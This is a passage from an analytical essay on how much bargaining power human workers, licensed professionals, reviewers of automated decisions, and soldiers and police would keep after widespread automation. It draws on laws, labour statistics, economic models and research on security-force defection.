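Workers who served a few rich owners would resemble court musicians. In 1761 the composer Joseph Haydn entered the service of the Esterházy family, Hungarian princes. His contract required him to wear a uniform, report twice a day for orders and write music for nobody else without permission. According to a well-known story, the court stayed so long at the prince's summer palace in 1772 that the musicians missed their families, so Haydn wrote a symphony in which the players stop one by one, put out their candles and leave. The prince understood, and the court went home the next day. But when the prince died in 1790, his successor dismissed most of the orchestra, and the musicians could not prevent it.

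Some buyers may want human service partly because it puts them above someone. Li and colleagues cite research in which luxury customers were less keen on robots because they wanted to feel superior to whoever served them, and robots did not give them that feeling. A customer who pays for that feeling is unlikely to keep an employee who makes demands.

Musicians could bargain harder when patrons competed for them. In 1809 Beethoven used a job offer from the king of Westphalia to persuade three Viennese aristocrats to promise him 4,000 florins a year if he stayed. Within a few years, Austria had devalued its currency, one patron had died and another had run into financial trouble, and Beethoven had to fight for his money. Later musicians depended less on single patrons because they sold concert tickets and sheet music to many middle-class customers, most of whom would have much less to spend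 if wages disappeared.

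## Work for which the law requires a human

A hospital that replaced all its doctors with machines would break the law. People can therefore keep legally reserved work even if no customer would pay extra for a person to do it. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so attendants still fill drivers' tanks there, while drivers in nearly every other state have long filled their own.

Whether a legally protected job brings leverage depends on what the law allows the worker to refuse and how easily somebody could change the law.

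### Four kinds of rule

Some laws reserve certain offices and jobs for people. The US Constitution requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 and to have been citizens for seven years, and judges and jurors must also be people. In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree gave Rama formal responsibility for the system. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June 2026 requires staff and contractors in public schools to be "natural people", according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026).

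Licences reserve tasks for people who have qualified to do them. A California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The state has also banned lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

A growing number of laws let machines make decisions but require a person to review them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

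The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can override the output or stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, two competent people must confirm the match before anybody acts on it, though governments can exempt police and border officials. Article 14 will apply to AI used in employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*.

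Governor Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies mainly on one must have a person corroborate the decision, but that person may use the same data as the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

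Labour contracts can limit automation as well. McGurk and Khachaturov cite the Writers Guild of America, whose 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios requires disclosure of AI-written material and limits when writers can be made to use AI. The dockworkers' contract keeps unmanned equipment out of East and Gulf coast ports until 2030. A union may waive SB 947 if its contract separately protects workers from algorithmic management, so unions can trade the waiver for something they want more.

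### A veto and a signature

Someone with a veto can stop a decision, and nobody else can approve it instead. In US trials for serious crimes the jury must be unanimous, so one juror in twelve can block a conviction. English judges used to punish jurors who acquitted against the judge's wishes. That largely ended with Bushell's Case in 1670, when a juror who had helped to acquit the Quaker William Penn won his release from prison. Prosecutors can retry a defendant after a jury fails to agree, but they cannot punish a juror for holding out.

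The reviewer under SB 947 is in a much weaker position. Her employer chooses her and can choose somebody more compliant next time. If she concludes that the machine's output is wrong, the employer may not use that output but can still fire the worker on other evidence.

| Kind of rule | What the person can refuse | How those in charge can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved office | a verdict, a ruling or a vote | wait for the term to end, add members or change the constitution |
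| Licence | to treat, certify or sign | find another licence holder or license more people |
| Required review | to confirm a machine's decision | give later cases to another reviewer |
| Labour contract | to work with machines that it forbids | wait for the contract to run out |

Licensed workers have little leverage alone but a lot when they act together. Suppose a clinic earns $20 on each of 1,000 machine-written prescriptions a day, and each needs a doctor's signature. If one doctor refuses and the clinic takes a day to find another, it loses $20,000. If every doctor in the state refuses for 30 days, it loses $600,000, and so does every similar clinic. Doctors' professional bodies could organize such a refusal, but reviewers work for thousands of separate employers and have no such body.

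Signing also carries a risk. McGurk and Khachaturov use "accountability labor" for work that people value because somebody answers for it, and they warn of "liability laundering", in which a person takes the blame for what a machine in effect decided. A doctor who could lose her licence over a bad prescription has good reason to refuse to sign it, but the clinic may find another doctor who will sign for a fee.

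### Whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers sometimes notice when a machine is wrong. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that scored the risk to children, and a fault made it display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

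Other studies have found much more automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) gave breast scans to 27 radiologists, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. All of them were qualified to catch the errors, so a licence does not guarantee independent judgement.

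People who review software's decisions at work are often in a hurry. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read one. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process speeds up payment. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That alone doesn't show that the clerks were careless, because the software may usually have been right.

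Courts can refuse to count a token review as human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to cut off drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. Britain has since replaced Article 22 with looser rules, but a decision there still counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR*).

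Better machines could make human review harder to justify. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong, she removes 500 errors and adds 180. If the machine improves and gets only 100 wrong, she removes 50 and adds 198, so the decisions would be better without her. She could still block them by refusing to sign, but her employer would then have a strong argument for abolishing her job.

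The legal scholar Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm and get democratic approval before adopting it, which *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* endorses. This could protect the public better than a hurried reviewer does, but it would also move the veto from reviewers to voters and their representatives, and the reviewers would lose their jobs.

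### How groups win protection

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries and occupations often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They want the state to limit who can enter their trade and to restrict substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to restrict margarine. Small groups often succeed because each member gains a lot, while each person outside the group loses too little to notice.

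Suppose a law reserves the work of 5,000 people who each earn $60,000 a year, and machines could do each job for $50,000. The rule costs the public $50 million a year, or $5 for each of ten million taxpayers, which is too little for most people to campaign over. If the cost of the machines falls to $5,000 per job, the rule costs $275 million a year, and the firm that sells the machines has a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

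The workers would also fight harder. A worker who loses a reserved job may give up only $10,000 a year if she can take the next-best job, but she loses the full $60,000 if there are no other jobs. In that case the 5,000 workers would lose $300 million a year, slightly more than the public would save, so Stigler's reasoning does not imply that repeal is certain. The firm, however, could spend its money on lobbyists now, while the workers would be defending wages they had not yet earned.

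California law requires the teacher of record for every California State University course to be human. The faculty won this protection early. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace teachers with AI, and no lawmaker had opposed a bill to prevent it. In *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes names the 29,000-member faculty union and the state labour federation as the law's sponsors.

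Broader bills met more resistance. The public schools bill originally included sweeping limits on education technology, such as a ban on requiring staff to use it. Local News Matters reports that legislators removed those limits because of concerns about how they would work, but kept the rule that staff must be human. Newsom vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill in October 2025, calling it "overly broad", according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That version covered hiring, promotion and contractors, all of which the 2026 law leaves out, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

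Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raises wages by 15 per cent and reduces employment by 29 per cent. Licence holders earn more partly because the rules keep other people out. After automation, they could keep that advantage only by excluding displaced workers who had no other work available.

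### Reserving work and opening it

A law that Illinois enacted in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative help but not to make therapeutic decisions, and violators face fines of up to $10,000. A chatbot such as Therabot could not legally offer therapy there on its own, however well it performed.

In January 2026 Utah let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor signing each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the pilot excludes riskier drugs such as opioid painkillers. Utah allowed the pilot by waiving its ordinary rules for one company, so its legislature never had to vote on whether prescribing should still require a human.

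Driving has opened further to machines. In August 2023 California let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. The state suspended Cruise's permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other cities. Governor Newsom twice vetoed bills, supported by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless lorries. New York City granted Waymo a test permit in August 2025 on the condition that a trained person sat at the wheel.

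Unions backed both the teachers' law and the lorry bills, so union support alone does not explain why only the teachers' law passed. One difference is that several companies had already invested heavily in driverless lorries, whereas few businesses depended on replacing professors. If that difference decided the outcome, groups of workers will find it easiest to win protection before machines can do their work, and hardest to keep it afterwards. National governments may also override local protection. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

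### Whether a law can outlast the power behind it

The main objection to relying on legal protection is that it is circular, because a group whose only leverage comes from a law needs some other leverage to stop the government from repealing that law. Leicht's doubts about handing out rights to computing power apply equally to a right to sign prescriptions.

American railway firemen kept a rule requiring their presence for about 25 years after the need for their work had gone, because railway workers could stop the trains. Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives and had much less to do on diesel ones, but in 1937 their union won an agreement that kept them on most large diesels. In 1963, with a national strike looming, Congress imposed arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railways abolish about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. Workers could not stop a fully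 automated railway by striking.

The best reply is that laws are harder to repeal than the objection assumes. Suppose three bodies must all agree to a repeal, and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing in any given year. If they decide independently, all three agree in 2.7 per cent of years, so the law lasts about 37 years on average, compared with about three years if one body could repeal it alone. Amending the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so if the Constitution reserves an office for a person, 13 states can block an amendment to change that.

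This kind of obstruction has helped protect Article 22. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the article, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states demanded that this structure stay, and a compromise text in April 2026 preserved it, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026). But the compromise would let a company call automation necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. Member states later agreed a position on the wider package, but talks could not start until the European Parliament had one too, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. If the talks fail, the existing Article 22 stays in force.

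This protects the wording of a law more than the work itself, because a government can grant exemptions, as Utah did, or stop enforcing the law without changing its wording. Oregon once banned self-service petrol, as New Jersey still does, but it made exceptions for rural areas and then ended the ban in 2023.

Vetoes also fail when one party controls everyone who holds them. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without votes from other parties. The government then lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that this broke EU law. By then the government had filled most of the posts, and few of the ousted judges got their old positions back.

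## How many workers would remain

In the United States, about 62.6 million people (38 per cent of workers) hold a licence for their work or have a job in a field where some buyers prefer a person. Only 17.1 million meet both conditions. Far fewer than that may have leverage, because employers could easily replace many of these workers and those in power could do without many of the rest.

### Three ways to count

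One way to estimate how many workers would remain is to score how much of each occupation's work AI could do or speed up, then add up employment in the occupations with low scores. Another is to count the people whose work is legally protected because it requires a licence. A third is to add up employment in fields where buyers may prefer a human, such as care, teaching, hospitality, the arts, sport and religion.

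The share of the workforce in each count depends on who is included in the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* counts 162.97 million employed people in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, down from 163.66 million a year earlier. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which leaves out the self-employed and most farm workers, counts 155.5 million jobs in May 2025.

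Britain had about 34 million people in work in 2025. Health, social work and education provided roughly a fifth of its jobs. The most similar American occupations employ 17 per cent of workers, but the British figure also covers cleaners, managers and office staff in hospitals and schools, so the real gap between the two countries is probably smaller.

### A full count for the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* is the best source for a full count because it gives both employment and licences for each occupational group. Seven of these groups roughly match the fields in which buyers might want a person.

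| Occupational group | People in work | Share with a licence | Licensed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health practitioners and technicians | 10.4m | 71.3% | 7.4m |
| Teaching, training and libraries | 9.5m | 48.3% | 4.6m |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.3m | 7.1% | 0.6m |
| Healthcare support | 5.8m | 33.4% | 1.9m |
| Personal care and service | 4.1m | 30.4% | 1.2m |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sport and media | 3.5m | 9.8% | 0.3m |
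| Community and social services, including clergy | 2.8m | 36.1% | 1.0m |
| All seven (from unrounded figures) | 44.3m | 38.5% | 17.1m |

Across the whole economy, 21.6 per cent of workers, or 35.3 million people, held a licence. Adding them to the 44.3 million gives 79.7 million, but this counts 17.1 million licensed nurses, teachers and others twice. Subtracting them once leaves 62.6 million. The survey covers only civilians, so the total excludes soldiers.

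| Rule | People | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| In one of the seven groups, or licensed | 62.6m | 38% |
| In one of the seven groups | 44.3m | 27% |
| In one of the groups other than food service | 36.1m | 22% |
| In one of the seven groups and licensed | 17.1m | 10% |
| Licensed health practitioner or technician | 7.4m | 5% |

The loosest rule counts too many licence holders, because a licence allows a person to do the work but doesn't always stop a machine from doing it. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in California without a licensed driver. Leaving out the 3.9 million licensed people in sales and transport would lower the total to 58.6 million. Counting licences also misses people protected by a contract, such as the dockworkers, or by a rule that somebody must review a machine's decision.

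The seven groups are also too broad. They include 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, whose customers probably care more about speed than about who serves them, and about 470,000 pharmacy technicians. If buyers of services care as little about human labour in general as the buyers of computer games did, most of the 44.3 million workers are less protected than their occupations suggest.

### Why exposure scores mislead

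In August 2026 the Bureau sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. The very high category contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed. Total employment in the low category is not necessarily the number of jobs that would survive.

The low category in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* can't be used to count the workers who would remain, because the categories show only which occupations are more exposed than others. The Bureau combined five sets of scores. Three rate what AI could do in each occupation, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked the occupations within each set, took the median rank for each type of score, and grouped occupations with similar results.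 If AI improved so much that every score rose by the same amount, every occupation would keep its rank, and the low category would be just as large.

The scores also depend heavily on what counts as exposure. In one of the five sources, Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Suppose a job has ten tasks of equal weight, and a language model could speed up three of them this much on its own and four more with extra software. The job is 30 per cent exposed if only the first three tasks count, 70 per cent if the other four count fully, and 50 per cent if those four count half. Someone who treats every job below 40 per cent as safe would count this job as safe only under the first measure. An exposed task may also still need a person to do it.

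The scores go out of date quickly. The three theoretical sets assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, did the rating for one of them. Most of the sets consider only language models, so manual jobs tend to score low regardless of what a capable robot could do.

Federal statisticians have changed their sources as AI improved. *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes how they began with scores that Felten and colleagues published in 2021 and later updated them with scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

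These two sets of exposure scores have predicted job losses poorly so far. The labour economist Levanon compared them with changes in employment and found that clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. Felten and colleagues had rated managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed. For one of the two sets, the correlation between exposure and job growth was +0.28, so the more exposed occupations grew slightly more on average. A few years of slow adoption can't show what would happen if machines could do everything, but the result is a reason not to treat the scores as forecasts.

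The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its forecasts mainly on past trends. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that healthcare support jobs will grow by 13.3 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and that office jobs will shrink by 4 per cent. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides, about one in seven of all the new jobs it forecasts. The Bureau adjusts for new technology only when it has strong evidence of lasting change, so these forecasts are a poor guide to near-universal automation.

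### How one task can keep a job human

All five sets of scores treat an occupation's tasks as independent of one another, but one task that machines can't do may keep a person in a job after they have taken over the rest. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, build this into an economic model. A job has a number of core tasks, τ, and a person keeps it until machines can do every one. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and the tasks in each job are a random selection, the chance that they can do all τ is β^τ. Therefore:

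share of jobs that people still fill = 1 − β^τ

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Jobs still filled, 5 core tasks | Jobs still filled, 10 core tasks | Jobs still filled, 20 core tasks | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 10% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |

The last column, which is not part of their model, gives the share of today's working hours that would still need a person if every task took the same time. With ten core tasks per job and 90 per cent of tasks automated, about 106 million American jobs would still include some human work, but that work would occupy only 16 million people at their present hours.

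Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses who each do ten tasks of equal length, and machines take over every task except sitting with frightened patients. The hospital could then employ ten nurses to sit with patients all day and dismiss the other 90, although all 100 jobs survive under the model's rule. It would need all 100 nurses only if patients wanted ten times as much company. Demand can grow when a service gets cheaper or better, but it won't necessarily grow enough to keep everyone in work.

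Random selection of tasks is a strong assumption. A job's tasks tend to resemble one another, so an AI system that can do one of a bookkeeper's tasks can probably do several. In the extreme case, where all of a job's tasks become automatable together, automating 90 per cent of tasks would leave only 10 per cent of jobs instead of 65 per cent.

In the same model, the jobs that survive may pay well. As β nears 1, the number of human jobs and the total income from work both shrink roughly in proportion to the tasks left, so average pay per job does not fall as a result. Pay can even rise if AI makes the remaining workers more productive. If 100 people earn 1 each, 99 lose their jobs, and the last one's pay rises to 5, total labour income falls by 95 per cent.

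Some of the other 99 would still want to do the work, even unpaid. In Jacobs's survey, about a third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, and 57 per cent of these said they would spend their time volunteering or caring for others if they had a guaranteed income instead. Even if people preferred human carers, paid carers could still face competition from volunteers.

### Fewer experts or more beginners

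The effect on workers depends as much on which tasks machines take over as on how many. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work that seemed easy to computerize 40 years ago. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them with the harder problems, so fewer people could do the job. Their wages rose 39 per cent and their numbers fell 32 per cent. Inventory systems and scanners took over the inventory clerks' skilled work, such as tracking and pricing, and left them with counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 per cent, but their numbers rose 175 per cent.

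Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Wages rose by 18 per cent when the expertise an occupation required increased by one standard deviation. They measured expertise indirectly, by how specialized the vocabulary in descriptions of the work was.

In this example, the number of workers and their total pay are both poor guides to leverage. The number of inventory clerks rose to 2.75 times its old level while their wage fell to 87 per cent of what it had been, so their total pay rose to about 2.4 times its old level. The accounting clerks' total pay fell by about 5 per cent. But if both groups went on strike, an employer could replace the inventory clerks more easily, because more people can do what is left of their job.

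Licensed work could change in the same way. Autor and Thompson suggest that AI that diagnoses illness could let nurse practitioners do work now reserved for doctors, and that doctors' pay might fall as a result. The Bureau expects the number of nurse practitioners to grow by 41 per cent by 2035. The number of licensed health workers would then rise, but each doctor's refusal would matter less because a clinic could ask more people for a signature.

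Any count based on today's occupations also misses jobs that don't exist yet. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, argue that new jobs only combine old abilities in new ways. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, takes reading, writing and judging results. A machine with all the basic abilities could do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

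A society could instead keep more people in work by reserving more jobs for them. Nottingham describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which labour stays scarce and wages keep rising because society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for humans, but the amount of lost output grows. Nottingham is wary of giving up growth so that people who already hold such jobs can earn more. She would rather use AI to help people master more complex work, but she accepts Trammell's point that high wages would increase the incentive to automate that work too.

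### Headcount, pay and essential output

Employment and pay give different impressions of how much these workers matter.

| US occupation, May 2025 | Share of jobs | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|
| Health practitioners and technicians | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Teaching, training and libraries | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 2.8% | between 1% and 2% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 2.5% | 1.2% |

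Since about 60 per cent of output goes to labour, health practitioners and technicians earn about 6 per cent of national income and teaching staff between 3 and 4 per cent.

No official statistic measures how much a group produces that the rest of the economy cannot do without, and headcount can be a very poor guide to it. The Bureau expects utilities to add 58,800 jobs by 2035, a rise of 9.8 per cent, which implies about 600,000 workers today. Home health and personal care aides outnumber them by about seven to one, but if the power, water and gas stopped, hospitals, factories and data centres would soon stop too. After near-universal automation, machines could probably run the power stations, because few customers care who does. The jobs best protected by buyers' preferences are mostly ones that other production does not depend on.

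Pay is a poor guide to a group's leverage because a wage reflects the value of a little more or less work, whereas a strike removes nearly all of the group's work at once. The production function used earlier for capital and labour can also be applied with a small group that earns 1 per cent of national income as one input and the rest of the economy as the other. If the group stops 99 per cent of its work and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output falls by about half. If machines are perfect substitutes for the group's work, output falls by about 1 per cent.

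Workers' leverage depends on how much essential output would be lost if they stopped working and the best machines replaced them. If doctors and nurses provide care worth 6 to a government, and machines could provide care worth 5.5 at the same cost, the government would lose 0.5 if all the doctors and nurses went on strike, whether there were one million of them or ten million. Headcount still matters for votes, and 62.6 million people could decide an election as long as elections count.

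Labour's share of income matters for politics too. Autor and Thompson worry that a democracy in which most citizens seem to take from the economy without contributing might not last. They think a steep fall in labour's share over the next decade or two could bring on a crisis while many people still have jobs.

Workers also save part of their wages, and those savings help pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" to mean the point at which income from machines alone can pay for further automation. Before that point, a fall in workers' savings could slow automation, although millions of separate savers would struggle to use this as a threat. In Edhan and Hellman's model, investors who expect wages to shrink can begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

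## Soldiers and police

Nurses and power workers can hurt a government only by stopping work. Soldiers and police can also overthrow it, or stand aside while a crowd does. Other groups' leverage depends on them as well, because a government can force strikers back to work, defy a court or cancel an election only if armed people carry out its orders.

### Why rulers need so many of them

About 20 million people worldwide are active-duty soldiers. A typical country has about 300 police officers per 100,000 people, which implies roughly 24 million police officers worldwide. Together, soldiers and police make up about 0.5 per cent of the world's population. China has about 2 million active troops, India nearly 1.5 million and the United States about 1.3 million. The United States also has some 700,000 police officers, for a combined total of about 2 million.

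Governments need many soldiers and police because using force takes a lot of labour. To keep 10,000 officers on the streets day and night, a government needs 42,000 if each works 40 hours a week. Watching people takes labour too. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers, who together made up about one in 60 of the country's 16 million people.

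Any soldier or police officer can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits how much a government can antagonize its security forces or harm the part of the population it recruits them from. If it goes too far with either, the forces may overthrow it or let somebody else do so.

### What happens when forces defect

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, not a few desertions. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, so nearly half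 of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without them.

Among campaigns that faced violent repression, a defection multiplied the odds of success over failure by 4.4. The multiplier was 46.5 for nonviolent campaigns and 2.1 for violent ones, though the violent result could easily be due to chance. The 46.5 applies to the ratio of successes to failures, although Stephan and Chenoweth describe it as making success 46 times likelier. If one nonviolent campaign in five would succeed without a defection, multiplying the odds by 46.5 would raise the success rate to about 92 per cent, which is less than five times as high. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 94 campaigns. According to a review in E-International Relations, the book that expanded the article (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011) found that defections raised the probability of success by 60 per cent.

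It is hard to tell whether defections cause a government to lose, because soldiers may defect when they see that it is losing. Stephan and Chenoweth concede that their data do not record the order of events well enough to establish causation. The data also tend to miss movements that governments crushed at the start.

The wider research is now in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the book's data and concluded that they give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns work much better than violent ones. They found some misreported results and others that disappeared after modest changes to the method. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* also lists a paper the two published in August, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly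 Strong*. The dispute is about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, so it does not directly undermine the finding on defections, but that finding relies on much the same data.

Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defections than violent ones, but their 2008 test did not confirm this. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think this is because researchers had lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. They found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the government or withdraw their support, whereas violent campaigns make them more likely to desert or change sides. A soldier who shirks deprives the ruler of force without giving it to anyone else, which was enough in Leipzig in 1989.

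### Leipzig and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and members of factory militias, and many marchers expected a massacre. Some militiamen never reported for duty. No clear order to attack came from Berlin, and the city's acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, let the march pass. Egon Krenz, soon to be the country's leader, approved the decision only afterwards. The crowd was larger the following Monday, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after the march.

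In May 1989, crowds in Beijing's suburbs stopped army lorries and talked to the soldiers, and the troops pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. His superiors had him arrested and sent his army in under another commander, and a court martial later sent him to prison. China's leaders also called in units from distant provinces. On the night of 3 June, the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

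Xu's refusal was braver than anything the Leipzig militiamen did, but it achieved less because his superiors could replace him. They had firmly decided to use force and had enough other units to do it. The East German leaders were undecided, and the Soviet Union, whose troops had saved their government from an uprising in 1953, would not help again.

### Why troops refuse or obey

The Leipzig militiamen worked in the same city as the marchers and might have recognized some of them. Bahrain's rulers had avoided this problem by the time of the 2011 protests. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the police were mostly Sunni, many of them recruited from Pakistan, Yemen and other countries. Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support them, and the protests failed.

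Pay and status also matter. Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, favoured his police and kept his army small and poorly funded. When the police shot protesters in the winter of 2010–11, the army did not rescue him, and he fled on 14 January. According to a popular story, General Rachid Ammar refused an order to fire on the crowd, but Tunisians still dispute whether anyone gave such an order.

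Many rulers try to prevent coups by promoting officers for loyalty and by setting up rival forces that watch each other. Kingma Neu (2018) argues that these measures often make an army less independent and effective, and that the resulting discontent emerges when protesters challenge the ruler. Dahl's *Military Defection* (2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used many of these measures. This may help explain why a government that looks stable can collapse within weeks.

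Dividing the forces doesn't always have this effect. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarizes a study by Dworschak, who distinguished units that a ruler creates for specialized tasks from those meant to balance one another. Specialized units were less likely to defect, while units set up as rivals had more grievances. Dworschak argues that the divisions affect soldiers' beliefs about who will win. A soldier who changes sides too early may be executed, so most wait until they expect others to follow. Large crowds make defection more likely partly because they lead soldiers to expect that others will defect too.

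### An army that can protect a ruler can replace him

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a country in which a rich elite wants to prevent democracy because voters would tax it. The elite can accept democracy or build an army to prevent it. If it builds an army, it can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them less and risk a coup.

A simplified version shows what loyalty costs. Suppose a successful coup would bring in a prize R, which N soldiers would share equally, and the coup would succeed with probability p. If soldiers get nothing after a failed coup, each will stay loyal only if:

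pay per soldier ≥ p × R / N

If the prize is $10 billion a year and a coup has a 40 per cent chance of success, a ruler with an army of 100,000 must pay each soldier $40,000 a year to stay loyal. If robots let the ruler manage with 1,000 soldiers who are just as able to seize power, each must get $4 million a year. The total is $4 billion in both cases. A smaller force therefore makes each soldier far richer, but it lowers the total only if it also makes a coup harder.

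Acemoglu and colleagues show that natural resources make power more valuable to soldiers, because those who take it also get the income from the resources. Revenue from machines would have a similar effect. NBER's summary of the research, *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, adds that greater inequality makes elites more likely to rely on an army and makes it harder for a democracy to prevent coups. A high share of income going to capital would increase that danger.

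Soldiers are also dangerous when they expect to lose their position. In the model, a new democracy cannot credibly promise to keep paying a large army it no longer needs, so the soldiers have a reason to seize power before reform. A foreign threat makes the promise more believable because the country still needs them for defense. Robots that could fight wars would remove this reassurance, and an army that expected them would have the same motive to seize power early.

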